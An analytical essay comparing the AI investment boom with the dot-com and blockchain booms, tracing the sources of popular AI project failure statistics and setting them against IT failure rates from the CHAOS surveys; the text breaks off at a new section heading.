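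Investors' returns support the view that the strategy was wrong. Goldfarb and colleagues looked at 138 internet start-ups that had each raised at least $3 million. Of these, 69 had closed and 17 had been sold or floated, and investors in those 86 lost 44.5% a year. If the 52 firms still operating had later sold for as much as the average of the 17, the return on the whole group would have been about 11% a year, well below what venture investors usually earn. But nearly half of the start-ups in the wider sample were still in business in 2004, so investors fared much worse than the firms did. Robert Hendershott found that a dollar of venture money put into dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001, almost entirely because of a handful of investments made before 1998.

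The cascade is harder to prove than the losses because nobody can observe the private hints investors receive. The model was also built after the crash to explain it, and it can produce many other histories. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that the institutions behind venture funds are too sophisticated to be as ignorant as the model requires, and that it better describes ordinary buyers of newly listed shares. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have argued that high NASDAQ prices could have been a rational response to great uncertainty.

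The current boom has some of the same features. The average private AI deal grew 46% in 2025, to $66.5 million, and the leading labs raise money on the theory that the biggest models and data centres will win. But deal sizes would also grow if that theory were correct, so we can't tell from their growth whether the boom is a hype cycle.

Customer behaviour is better evidence. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by Menlo Ventures, estimates that the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, received 69% of company spending on using generative AI in 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. This supports the view that size is an advantage. Being first seems to have helped much less. OpenAI started the generative boom, but Menlo estimates that it receives 31% of company spending on access to models through programming interfaces, against 55% for Anthropic. Google's share fell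 from 21% to 9% within a year. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so its ranking of Anthropic's rivals deserves some caution. If the shares are roughly right, though, customers switch easily, and the part of Get Big Fast that failed in 2000, the idea that a company that wins the market early will keep it, looks doubtful for AI as well.

### What a fashionable name was worth

When outsiders cannot judge a company's technology, its name affects its share price. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain varied little with how much of their business involved the internet. A later study by Cooper, Rau and three colleagues found that, after the crash, companies gained about 64% over sixty days by removing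 the dot-com from their names.

Blockchain repeated the pattern. Long Blockchain, the drinks maker whose shares had jumped when it adopted that name, lost its NASDAQ listing in 2018, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cancelled the registration of its shares in 2021. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) examined public companies that mentioned blockchain for the first time in an official filing. If the filing offered only vague plans, the share price rose over the following week and then lost the gain over roughly the next month.

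In the AI boom, doubtful labelling began among private companies. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the products of about 40% of them. Third parties such as start-up databases had often applied the label, so the founders were not necessarily lying. But they had a reason not to correct it, because MMC also found that start-ups with the AI label raised 15% to 50% more money than other software firms.

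US authorities have accused some founders and firms of lying about their use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand.

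This evidence makes it likely that investors responded to the AI label much as they did to the internet and blockchain labels. It also casts some doubt on counts of AI companies, including the 3,499 that Stanford HAI lists as newly funded in 2025. Relabelling probably affects the dollar totals much less, since so much of the money goes to a few companies that clearly build AI. It is weak evidence about the technology itself, since it happened with both the internet and blockchain.

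### Four conditions for a bubble

Goldfarb and Kirsch later compared 58 technologies in their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019). Some had produced a speculative bubble and others had not, so the conditions they propose do not come only from famous crashes, which is the flaw in most lists of warning signs. A bubble is more likely, they argue, when four things are present:

- uncertainty about who will make money from the technology, and how;
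- "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology, so that investors can bet on it directly;
- inexperienced investors who are able to buy in;
- a persuasive story that leads many people to expect the same thing.

Blockchain met all four conditions, mainly because of cryptocurrency. Anyone with a phone could buy a token, and the story that shared ledgers would remove middlemen was simple and applied to nearly every industry. Enterprise blockchain offered much less to speculate on. Groups of banks and large companies such as IBM ran many of the projects, and a failed pilot barely affected their share prices. Investors could find few pure plays, and Long Blockchain was one of the stocks they could buy instead.

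AI only partly met these criteria between 2018 and 2024. There was plenty of uncertainty and a powerful story, but OpenAI and Anthropic were private, so most people could buy shares only in chip makers or in big firms with many other businesses. In November 2026, Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record, $75 billion, in June. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors. By the end of 2026, small investors could buy shares in a pure-play AI company, so the case for calling AI a bubble on these criteria was stronger than in 2024.

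Investors did not behave in November 2026 as they had in 1999, when the average new US share rose about 70% on its first day. Anthropic's rose 17%, on a day when US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company ended the day worth $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), below the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that the press had expected a few weeks earlier. Buyers presumably based that lower valuation on something other than the advance publicity.

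The conditions also concern share prices, so even if AI fully met all of them, that would not mean companies were wrong to use it. The first condition, uncertainty about how anyone will make money, can shrink over time, so the labs' revenue is the most important thing to check.

### What customers paid

Menlo Ventures puts companies' spending on generative AI at $1.7 billion in 2023, $8.5 billion in 2024 and $33 billion in 2025. By September 2026 it had reached an annual rate of $176.8 billion, which is recent spending scaled up to a full year, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元* (岳, 2026). Actual spending for 2026 will probably be lower because spending was growing so quickly.

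For blockchain, the market-research firm IDC predicted in 2021 that organisations would spend $6.6 billion on it that year and $19 billion in 2024. Much of this money was going to consultants and IT services, which companies buy when they are building pilots. IDC's figures are forecasts with a broader scope than Menlo's estimates, so a precise comparison is impossible. Still, generative AI was earning less from companies in 2023 than IDC had expected blockchain to earn in 2021, so sales alone gave no reason at that point to favour AI. AI moved ahead in 2025, and the gap became enormous in 2026.

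Menlo Ventures has a stake in Anthropic, which raises the question of how far to trust its figures. They come from a market model and a survey, which in 2026 covered nearly 400 US decision-makers, and they change between editions. The previous edition of *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* gave $37 billion for 2025 and $11.5 billion for 2024. According to its notes, those totals included model training (Menlo Ventures, 2025). The 2026 edition counts training separately, which may explain the difference. Definitions matter even more when comparing sources. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* lists estimates of the "AI market" for 2025 ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's forecast of $1.478 trillion, and argues that each is right about what it measures. Broad totals include a great deal of equipment, so they partly measure the investment boom itself.

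Anthropic's accounts are a useful check because the company had to publish them before selling shares and is legally liable for errors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares, so the total is a poor basis for comparison with dot-com losses. The operating loss was $693 million, and the business generated $3.9 billion in cash.

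The accounts also give a rough idea of the speed of growth. Leaving out share-based pay and some donations, Anthropic made $1.6 billion in the half-year, with a margin of minus 13% in the first quarter and plus 19% in the second. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two quarters' revenues in billions of dollars, then

$$Q_1 + Q_2 = 16.3, \qquad -0.13\,Q_1 + 0.19\,Q_2 = 1.6$$

which gives about 4.7 and 11.6. Revenue more than doubled in one quarter and reached an annual rate of about $46 billion. Menlo's estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together were taking $122.7 billion a year from companies by September is plausible on that trajectory, although Anthropic's revenue also includes consumers.

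No company that sold blockchain ledgers to businesses ever produced accounts like these, and the online shops of 1999 failed when their figures came out. This is the most important difference between the booms, but it has limits. One is that some of the revenue is investors' money, because start-ups that sell AI tools pay the labs for models, often with venture capital. Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. Dot-coms similarly bought advertising from one another, and that revenue stopped when the funding did. Another limit is that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one or two would hurt the company.

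Payment also does not prove that customers benefit. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) found that only 10% of the organisations it surveyed had a finance-reviewed figure for the return on their AI infrastructure, yet 63% planned to adopt a new or additional platform within a year. Firms also paid for blockchain pilots without verified returns, but they did not multiply their spending fivefold in a year. It seems unlikely that so many finance departments would allow such an increase for a useless product.

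AI spending is rising faster than the number of organisations that pay for it because companies are moving from buying staff access to paying for work by AI agents, according to THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. Menlo estimates that $34 billion of the $77.3 billion companies spend on AI applications goes to writing software. The revenue is therefore strong evidence that AI works commercially for some tasks and some firms, but weaker evidence about how the typical company's pilot performs.

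Shareholders can also lose money on companies with real customers. Cisco, which made networking equipment for the internet, was profitable and had about $19 billion in sales in its 2000 financial year. At the market's peak investors valued it at more than $500 billion, but by late 2002 its shares had lost over 80% of their value. Anthropic's first-day value was about 28 times its annual rate of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a multiple close to Cisco's. Anthropic is growing far faster than Cisco was, so the price may prove justified, but its revenue alone does not show that it is.

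### Who pays for the data centres

Venture funds and stock-market investors financed the dot-coms. The AI boom involves much more physical investment, and until recently five rich companies paid for most of it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose from $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their operating cash flow for the first time.

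Technology firms are filling the gap with leases, joint ventures, private loans and specially created companies that own the buildings and borrow against them. This keeps the debt off the technology firms' balance sheets, but repayment still depends on a small number of tenants continuing to need the space. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that the arrangement makes risks harder to see and more likely to occur at the same time.

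The best historical parallel is probably the building of telephone and fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. Many of the companies that laid the cable went bankrupt, and others used it cheaply for years afterwards. An AI data centre would leave less behind, because much of its cost is computing equipment, which goes out of date much sooner than buried fibre. A 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion, and roughly two thirds of that is computing equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US building programme will cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the canals, the railways or the telecoms boom took.

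Even $176.8 billion a year from companies looks small next to that sum, although the same data centres also serve consumers, advertising and ordinary cloud computing. Wachter and Wachter conclude in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. The companies that sold enterprise blockchain faced no comparable risk, since a few abandoned projects brought them only embarrassment and a modest write-off.

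*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that the boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.6%, using the Federal Reserve's main economic model to work out how the economy would have looked without it. Data-centre spending has risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, so it has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The rest of the increase comes from higher share prices, which encourage people to spend. The estimate leaves out any gains in productivity, which Furman considers small so far.

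Those share-price gains are concentrated in a few companies. Since ChatGPT appeared, seven firms have provided about two fifths of the increase in the value of the US stock market. Their own value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. If the building stopped and the AI share-price gains vanished, the model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, which is well short of a recession. Furman treats this as only one model's result. The simulation covers a fall in building and in share prices, but not defaults on the loans that Van Nieuwerburgh describes. Defaults would do further damage, and their size is difficult to estimate because so much of the borrowing is hidden from view.

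## Surveys behind the claim that most AI projects fail

Companies multiplied their spending on generative AI while they kept reading that most AI projects fail. That claim rests mostly on six figures: 85%, 87%, "more than 80 percent", 30%, 42% and 95%. Only the 42% and the 95% come from surveys. The 85% and the 30% are forecasts, and the citations for the 87% and the "more than 80 percent" don't lead back to any data.

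### Forecasts that people quote as findings

Gartner (2018) published the 85% figure in a February press release about its yearly survey of chief information officers. Only 4% of them had put AI to use, and another 46% had plans to. In a passage on the shortage of data skills, Gartner predicted that through 2022, 85% of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" because of bias in the data, the algorithms or the teams in charge. It did not explain how it reached that number. The survey is very unlikely to have been the basis, since so few respondents had an AI system to report on.

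An erroneous outcome is also different from a failed project. A fraud detector trained on skewed data may wrongly block some customers' cards and still save the bank far more than it costs, while a model that makes almost no mistakes can fail because nobody uses it. Writers dropped this distinction within the year. Kidd's *Why does Gartner predict up to 85% of AI projects*, on the blog of the software company BMC, said that 85% of AI projects would fall short. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* traces the popular claim that 85% of projects "fail to deliver" to a loose reading of Gartner's sentence.

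An older Gartner figure may have added to the confusion. In 2015 the firm estimated that 60% of big data projects, which store and analyse very large datasets and need not involve AI, would fail over the next two years, according to INFORMS (2019), the professional society for operations research. In 2017 the Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker said the true rate was probably closer to 85%, according to *Solving The Last Mile Problem For Data Science Project Success* (TheWAY, 2019). Gartner had therefore applied the 85% figure both to big data projects that fail and to AI projects that give wrong answers, and many readers must have taken the two for one statistic. TheWAY already describes Heudecker's figure as a failure rate for data science.

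The 30% figure has kept its original meaning better. In July 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. The Milwaukee School of Engineering lists poor data quality and unclear business value among the common reasons for failure. Gartner's forecast looks mild compared with its own earlier surveys. In 2022 the firm reported that 54% of AI projects got from pilot to production, so 46% did not. If companies had dropped only 30% of their generative projects and put the rest into use, generative AI would have done better than earlier AI. According to *Confronting the tension between executive pressure for AI integration timelines*, a 2026 compilation of survey results, Gartner had raised the forecast by 2025 to 50%, which is close to the 46% from 2022.

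### The 87% and the 80%

People usually quote the 87% as the share of data science projects that never reach production. It spread from a sponsored article that VentureBeat ran in July 2019, after Deborah Leff, an IBM executive, quoted it at a VentureBeat conference. The same compilation traces it to a 2017 guest article in the trade publication CIO Dive by James Roberts, chief data scientist at the consultancy Quisitive. Roberts wrote, without naming a survey or sample, that "a mere 13%" of data and analytics projects reach completion and that only 8% of company leaders are completely satisfied with those that do.

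The 87% comes from subtracting 13 from 100, but the wording changed along the way. "Completion" became "production", and "data and analytics projects", which could include a new sales dashboard, became "data science projects". Firms selling tools for running machine learning then applied the figure to machine learning models.

In 2017, Karl Rexer, who regularly surveys data scientists, reported that 13% of them said their models *always* got deployed. The other 87% would include someone whose models are deployed nine times out of ten. Any link between this survey and Roberts's figure is a guess, but a figure like Rexer's could easily be misreported as one like Roberts's.

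The "more than 80 percent" figure has a better reputation because people attribute it to RAND, a large American research organisation. RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in August 2024, draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers who had at least five years' experience of building AI systems. Such interviews cannot produce a failure rate, and RAND did not present one as its own. It wrote in its newsletter that "by some estimates" more than 80 percent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for IT projects without AI.

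RAND's estimates probably came from one of two earlier articles. Bojinov (2023), in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*, wrote in Harvard Business Review that "some estimates" put the failure rate as high as 80%, almost double the rate for corporate IT a decade earlier. RAND makes the same two claims in nearly the same words. Kahn (2022), in *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?*, reported in Fortune that business leaders in recent surveys had put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. Kahn's article is a profile of Arijit Sengupta, whose company Aible sells AI software and promises customers a positive effect within 30 days or their money back. Neither article names the source of its figures, so RAND's estimates can't be traced to a specific study through either one.

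Journalists then credited the number to RAND. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presented it as RAND's own result and compared AI projects with technology start-ups, although RAND had compared them with IT projects. ITPro more carefully attributed it to research "cited by RAND".

RAND's own evidence is more useful than its borrowed number. The interviewees described five root causes:

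- managers misunderstand, or explain badly, the problem they want AI to solve;
- the organisation lacks the data to train a good model;
- the team cares more about using the newest technology than about the users' problem;
- the infrastructure for managing data and running finished models is inadequate;
- the problem is too hard for current AI.

Only the last of these is a limit of the technology. RAND therefore advised leaders to commit each team to one specific problem for at least a year. Many companies also impose agile development, the practice of building software in short cycles, on their AI teams, and some interviewees had trouble with it.

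Bojinov describes a failure at LinkedIn that had another cause. A team there built an AI tool that cut an analysis from days to a few hours in early tests, but few people used it after the launch. The intended users did not understand the tool, because the team had made it so simple to use that nobody could see how it worked. They also did not know who would take the blame if it was wrong.

The 65 interviews have two weaknesses as evidence about causes. Engineers and data scientists are more likely to notice their managers' mistakes than the managers are, so a study of executives might have ranked the causes differently. RAND also asked about failed projects but not a matching set of successful ones. If successful projects also start with vague goals and messy data, which seems likely, those conditions explain less about failure than they appear to.

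### What MIT NANDA counted

The 95% figure does come from original research, though less of it than the figure's fame suggests. Challapally and colleagues interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Estrada, whose Fortune article made the figure famous, gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, and other outlets repeated those numbers, as Wiblin (2026) points out. Few readers could check them, because the article linked to a form where they had to request the report and explain their interest in it. MIT's press office later said that MIT investigators had taken part in the work but that it was unpublished.

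The figure rests on the chart of task-specific tools described earlier, in which 60% of organisations had investigated a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had succeeded with one. So a quarter of the organisations that piloted a tool succeeded with one. For general chatbots, Challapally and colleagues put this rate at about 83%, slightly above the 80% that the chart's rounded shares imply. They played this down, arguing that chatbots help individual workers without improving profits. Wiblin replies that if each employee gets more done, a competently run company should be able to profit from it.

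The one-in-four conversion rate is a fairer summary than the 95% failure rate, but it is even less certain. If the percentages come from the 52 interviews, then 5% is two or three organisations. Assuming it was three, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 16%. The conversion rate divides the same three successes by the ten or so organisations that had run a pilot, which gives an interval from 7% to 65%. These calculations assume a random sample, which this was not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

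The study defines success in two ways, as reaching production and as having a marked effect on productivity or profit, and its appendix adds a third, deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets. According to the appendix, the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, any pilot they measured this way must have finished by December 2024. The study therefore describes projects built on models from 2024 or earlier.

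Wiblin objects that the standard is extremely high, since a project that breaks even, or that will pay off next year, counts as a failure. That is true of the size of the effect required, but a remark from a user or an executive was enough proof. Wiblin also overstates the tools' success by concluding that a quarter of custom AI tools "rapidly turn a profit". A tool could qualify by raising productivity alone, and the quarter depends on the handful of interviews that Wiblin calls too few to teach anyone anything about AI.

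Challapally and colleagues probably had better data than they published. Their interview guide includes questions about how many generative AI pilots the organisation had launched since January 2024 and how many of those it now ran at scale. The answers would have given a conversion rate for pilots, which is what people often take the 95% to be. The published chart shows only shares of organisations.

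Another of the study's results is hard to reconcile with the chart. The study reports that tools developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built in-house about 33% of the time. Any mixture of the two would reach deployment at least 33% of the time, yet only a quarter of the organisations with pilots had a success. Perhaps "deployment" was a looser test than "successfully implemented". Or the two numbers may be shares of the successful tools, with two thirds coming from partners and one third from in-house teams. A table in the same study labels them "% of Deployments", and they add up to 100%. If they are shares, they don't show which route is more likely to work, because many more organisations in the sample had tried building in-house.

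This matters because the study's main advice is "buy, don't build." Wiblin notes that all four people behind the study were working on AI agents or the software frameworks that connect them. He also notes that the study names such frameworks, including their own NANDA project, as part of the remedy. They disclosed no conflict of interest. They may well be right that AI tools fail because the tools do not remember or learn from corrections. One lawyer told them that her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but that she still drafted with ChatGPT, which gave better answers. Still, respondents ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most common barrier, and an agent with a better memory would not obviously fix that.

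Challapally and colleagues disclose many of the limits. They describe the chart as "directionally accurate" and based on individual interviews, not company records. They warn that organisations willing to talk may be unusually adventurous or unusually cautious, and that six months may be too short to judge a complex system, which would understate success. They give no similar warning about the denominator. The headlines included none of their cautions.

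Three other surveys also produced figures of about 5%, but the four surveys asked about different things and set different standards, so their similar results don't confirm one another. The consultancy BCG found in 2025 that 5% of some 1,250 firms achieve value from AI at scale. About 6% of respondents to McKinsey's survey credit AI with at least 5% of their operating profit. In a survey by the software company Cleanlab, 95 of 1,837 respondents (5%) had AI agents in production. The compilation quoted above cites this agreement in defense of the figure and calls it the most robust finding of all. But you can get a figure near 5% from almost any population if you raise the standard until few people meet it, just as 5% of adults are taller than some height.

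### Surveys that asked about projects

A few surveys did ask what share of an organisation's AI projects reach production, the question that the famous figures seem to answer. From 2019 to 2025, the share stayed close to half. Gartner (2022) reported an average of 54%, compared with 53% in its 2019 survey. A Gartner survey of 644 respondents in May 2024 found 48%, and an average of eight months between prototype and production. In 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research firm, surveyed 1,006 IT and business professionals in North America and Europe and found that the average organisation had scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept before production.

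S&P Global's other result attracted more attention. The share of companies that had abandoned *most* of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The stated margin of error is three percentage points, so chance does not explain the jump. Its meaning is less clear, because a company can join this group while doing better. For example, a company might start two projects one year and drop one, then start 20 the next year and drop 11. It would have abandoned most of its projects in the second year, but produced nine working systems instead of one. After the rush into generative AI in 2023 and 2024, many companies had far more projects to abandon. The 42% is also a share of companies, so it can't be used to test Gartner's forecast that companies would drop at least 30% of generative AI *projects*. The 46% figure is a closer match, and it is consistent with that forecast.

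Surveys limited to generative AI have lower numbers. In late 2024 the consultancy Deloitte found that nearly 70% of more than 2,770 respondents had moved 30% or fewer of their experiments into production. To get an average from this, assume that those organisations had moved 15% on average and the others 65%, the middle of each range:

$$0.70 \times 15\% + 0.30 \times 65\% = 30\%$$

Informatica, which sells data-management software, found in 2025 that 67% of 600 data chiefs had moved fewer than half of their generative AI pilots into production, which is consistent with an average of 30%. Roughly half of all AI projects reached production according to Gartner, and perhaps a third of generative ones according to Deloitte. The difference may be due to generative AI itself, or only to many of the generative pilots still running.

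Older machine learning looked worse in surveys that counted companies. In 2020 Algorithmia, which sold software for deploying models, reported that only 22% of companies using machine learning had put any model into production. Gartner's 53% from the year before counts projects. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because a company with no model in production has a conversion rate of zero. The surveys probably used very different samples.

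### Is conversion rising?

The research firm ISG found that 31% of AI use cases were in production in 2025, double the share a year earlier. Deloitte's 2026 report found that a quarter of respondents had moved 40% or more of their pilots into production. Set beside the earlier surveys, they look like this:

| Survey | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2019 | AI projects | 53% reached production |
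| Algorithmia, 2020 | Companies using machine learning | 22% had a model in production |
| Gartner, 2022 | AI projects | 54% reached production |
| Gartner, 2024 | AI projects | 48% reached production |
| Deloitte, 2024 | Respondents' organisations | Nearly 70% had moved 30% or fewer of their generative experiments |
| S&P Global, 2025 | Proofs of concept | 46% scrapped |
| ISG, 2025 | AI use cases | 31% in production, double 2024 |
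| Deloitte, 2026 | Respondents' organisations | 25% had moved 40% or more of their pilots |

Only Gartner asked the same question over several years. Its results were flat and then fell slightly, but they end in 2024. Deloitte's two results cannot be compared directly because the threshold rose from 30% to 40%. In 2024 about 30% of organisations had passed the 30% mark, so fewer had passed 40%, and the later figure of 25% could be a rise, a fall or no change.

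ISG's doubling is the best sign of improvement, but part of it may come from arithmetic. ISG measured the share in production at one moment, and that share depends on how many projects are still young. Let $c$ be the fraction of pilots that eventually reach production, $d$ the time this takes in years, and $g$ the factor by which the number of new pilots grows each year. Only pilots older than $d$ can have got there, and when starts grow at a steady rate these make up a fraction $g^{-d}$ of all pilots so far. The share in production is then

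$$s = c \, g^{-d}$$

If $c$ is one half and $d$ is eight months, in line with Gartner's surveys, the share in production is 31% when companies start twice as many pilots each year as the year before, and 15% when they start six times as many. A slowdown from sixfold to twofold growth would therefore eventually double the share in production, even if each pilot were as likely to succeed as before. These growth rates are invented, and conversion may have improved too. But a 31% share in production and a 50% conversion rate can describe the same projects, and neither figure means that the remaining projects have failed.

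Surveys of financial results show at most a slow improvement. *Why Most Companies Are Failing at Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported on a survey of nearly 2,500 executives by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG, in which seven in ten companies had seen little or no impact from AI. BCG found in 2024 that 74% of companies had yet to show tangible value, and in 2025 that 60% were generating no material value. In January 2026 the accountancy firm PwC reported that 56% of 4,454 chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. The compilation describes the change between BCG's two surveys as a worsening, although the share without value fell by 14 points. BCG changed the wording, so the two figures don't reliably show a change in either direction. The pool of companies also changed. Companies that have just adopted AI have no results yet, which holds the average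 down even if every existing user is improving.

Progress is just as hard to measure for AI agents. In August 2025, Cleanlab found that about 5% of respondents had agents in production, while a Gartner survey from the same year found that 17% of organisations had deployed them. The gap probably reflects different respondents and the looser meaning of "deployed", so it isn't evidence of growth. The steep rise in company spending on generative AI is a better sign that more tools are going into use, because pilots alone are unlikely to account for so much money.

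### Who asks, who answers and why pilots end

Most of these surveys come from firms that sell something to companies worried about failure, and the cause they find often matches what they sell. Informatica sells data management tools, and its survey found that data quality and readiness was the joint top obstacle to AI. BCG advises companies on how to reorganise, and attributes 70% of AI difficulties to people and processes. The consultancy Pertama Partners reported in 2026 that 54% of projects with clear measures of success agreed in advance succeeded, compared with 12% of the rest, but these figures may be based partly on its own clients. Sengupta told Fortune that data scientists care too much about accuracy and too little about money. He cited a contest in which high-school pupils using Aible's software beat university data science students at deciding when a hospital should discharge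 patients.

A commercial interest affects which questions get asked and how alarming the headline is, but it does not make a diagnosis wrong. RAND sells none of these products, and most of the root causes it identifies also concern people, data and organisation.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much. People who fill in a survey at an AI conference, as some of NANDA's respondents did, are not typical managers, and Informatica put its questions about data to data executives. Answers also vary by rank within a single survey. Deloitte found in 2024 that 25% of top executives thought generative AI was already transforming their organisation, compared with 8% of the people below them. If a survey reached more top executives one year than the next, it could show a fall in AI's value that had not happened.

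Failure rates also count abandoned pilots as failures even if the company never expected to keep them. An interviewee from a drug company in Packt's *Why AI projects fail* said that more than 80% of vaccines fail and nobody complains, because that is how research works. Another, in Packt's *Why do AI projects fail?*, was happy to fail four times if the fifth attempt worked.

Cheaper pilots should raise the failure rate, even at a well-run company. In a hypothetical example, a successful tool is worth $1 million, and a company has 100 ideas whose chances of success are spread evenly between zero and 40%. An idea is worth piloting if its chance of success times $1 million exceeds the cost of the pilot. When a pilot costs $200,000, the company tries the 50 ideas with a chance above 20%. About 15 succeed, so 70% fail, and the company makes $5 million. When a pilot costs $20,000, it tries 95 ideas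 and about 20 succeed, so the failure rate rises to 79% and the profit to about $18 million. Generative AI made pilots much cheaper because teams could try ideas on a rented model without collecting data and training their own. This probably explains some of the rise in abandonment after 2023.

This defence covers fewer projects than its supporters suggest, because it only works for trials that cost little and end quickly. It does not apply to a company that paid for a full system and then found that its staff preferred what they had before, as happened with the LinkedIn team and the lawyer's firm. The surveys rarely record what a project cost or how long it ran, so readers cannot tell a sensible experiment from an expensive mistake.

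These surveys also did not follow a comparison group of similar projects without AI in the same companies. RAND's claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects compares two figures taken from other sources. Goedecke (2025), in *Is it worrying that 95% of AI enterprise projects fail?*, also relies on other sources' figures but concludes that AI projects succeed at roughly the same rate as ordinary corporate IT. Goedecke compares NANDA's results with those of the CHAOS report, a survey of IT projects, and considers their definitions of success close enough, though they are not very close. In CHAOS, a project succeeds if it finishes in a reasonable time, stays within budget and satisfies its users. NANDA's chart required a marked effect on productivity or profit. A project can therefore meet either definition and fail the other. A new payroll system that meets all the CHAOS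 criteria but has no effect on productivity or profit would fail by NANDA's definition, while an AI tool that doubled a team's output would succeed by it even if the tool came in late and over budget, which would make it a failure in CHAOS.

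## Failure rates of ordinary corporate IT projects

RAND's claim that AI projects fail twice as often as other IT projects and Goedecke's claim that the two do about equally well both depend on a failure rate for ordinary IT. The rate people usually quote comes from the Standish Group, an American research firm that has published its CHAOS surveys of software projects since 1994. The main alternative is studies based on company and government budget records, which reach very different findings about the typical project.

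### The CHAOS surveys

The Standish Group's first *Chaos Report* (1994) drew on answers from 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. Standish counted a project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with every feature in the original specification. A "challenged" project went into operation late, over budget and with features missing. An "impaired" project was cancelled. By these definitions, 16.2% of projects were successful, 52.7% were challenged and 31.1% were impaired.

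The combined failure rate of 84% counts both cancelled projects and projects that were finished late. CONFIRM, a $165 million car-rental and hotel reservation system, was cancelled, and American Airlines and its partners Marriott, Hilton and Budget ended up in a lawsuit over it. A payroll system that arrived two months late and then paid everyone correctly for ten years would also count as a failure. CONFIRM's collapse did not show that computerised reservations were a bad idea, because Hyatt built a working system for $15 million, ahead of schedule.

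Standish later changed what counted as success and as failure:

| Survey | What counted as success | Successful | Challenged | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | On time, on budget, all specified features | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| 2010 | On time, on budget, required features | 37% | 42% | 21% |
| 2015, old definition | On time, on budget, a good number of the features | 36% | 45% | 19% |
| 2015, new definition | On time, on budget, satisfied users | 29% | 52% | 19% |
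| 2020 | On time, on budget, satisfied users | 31% | 50% | 19% |

The share of IT projects that fail outright has stayed close to one in five since 2010. The 2020 figures come from OpenCommons' *CHAOS Report on IT Project Outcomes*. By 2010, "failed" also included systems that companies received but never used (Standish Group, *The CHAOS Manifesto*, 2011).

These averages combine kinds of project with very different results. In the Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015*, which covers more than 25,000 projects, 61% of small projects succeeded and 7% failed, while 6% of the largest succeeded and 43% failed. Projects that used a purchased application without modifying it succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 22% or 23% for those that wrote one from scratch. An IT failure rate therefore depends heavily on how many large custom systems are in the sample.

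Standish also found that projects with vague goals succeeded more often (38%) than projects with precise ones (22%), which surprised its analysts. Perhaps managers with vague goals are more easily satisfied with the result. Pertama Partners' figures for AI projects show the opposite pattern.

Standish sells advice on breaking large projects into small ones, and its surveys tend to support that advice. *Endless Modernization* (Johnson and Mulder, 2020), a Standish paper, goes further and concludes that the only sure way to avoid failed software projects is to stop running projects and adopt "Infinite Flow", a method of continuous small changes that Standish promotes. Modernisation work resembling this method had a failure rate of 1%. But Standish decided which projects resembled its method, and replacing part of a working system in small steps is easier than building a new one.

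### Why researchers distrust the figures

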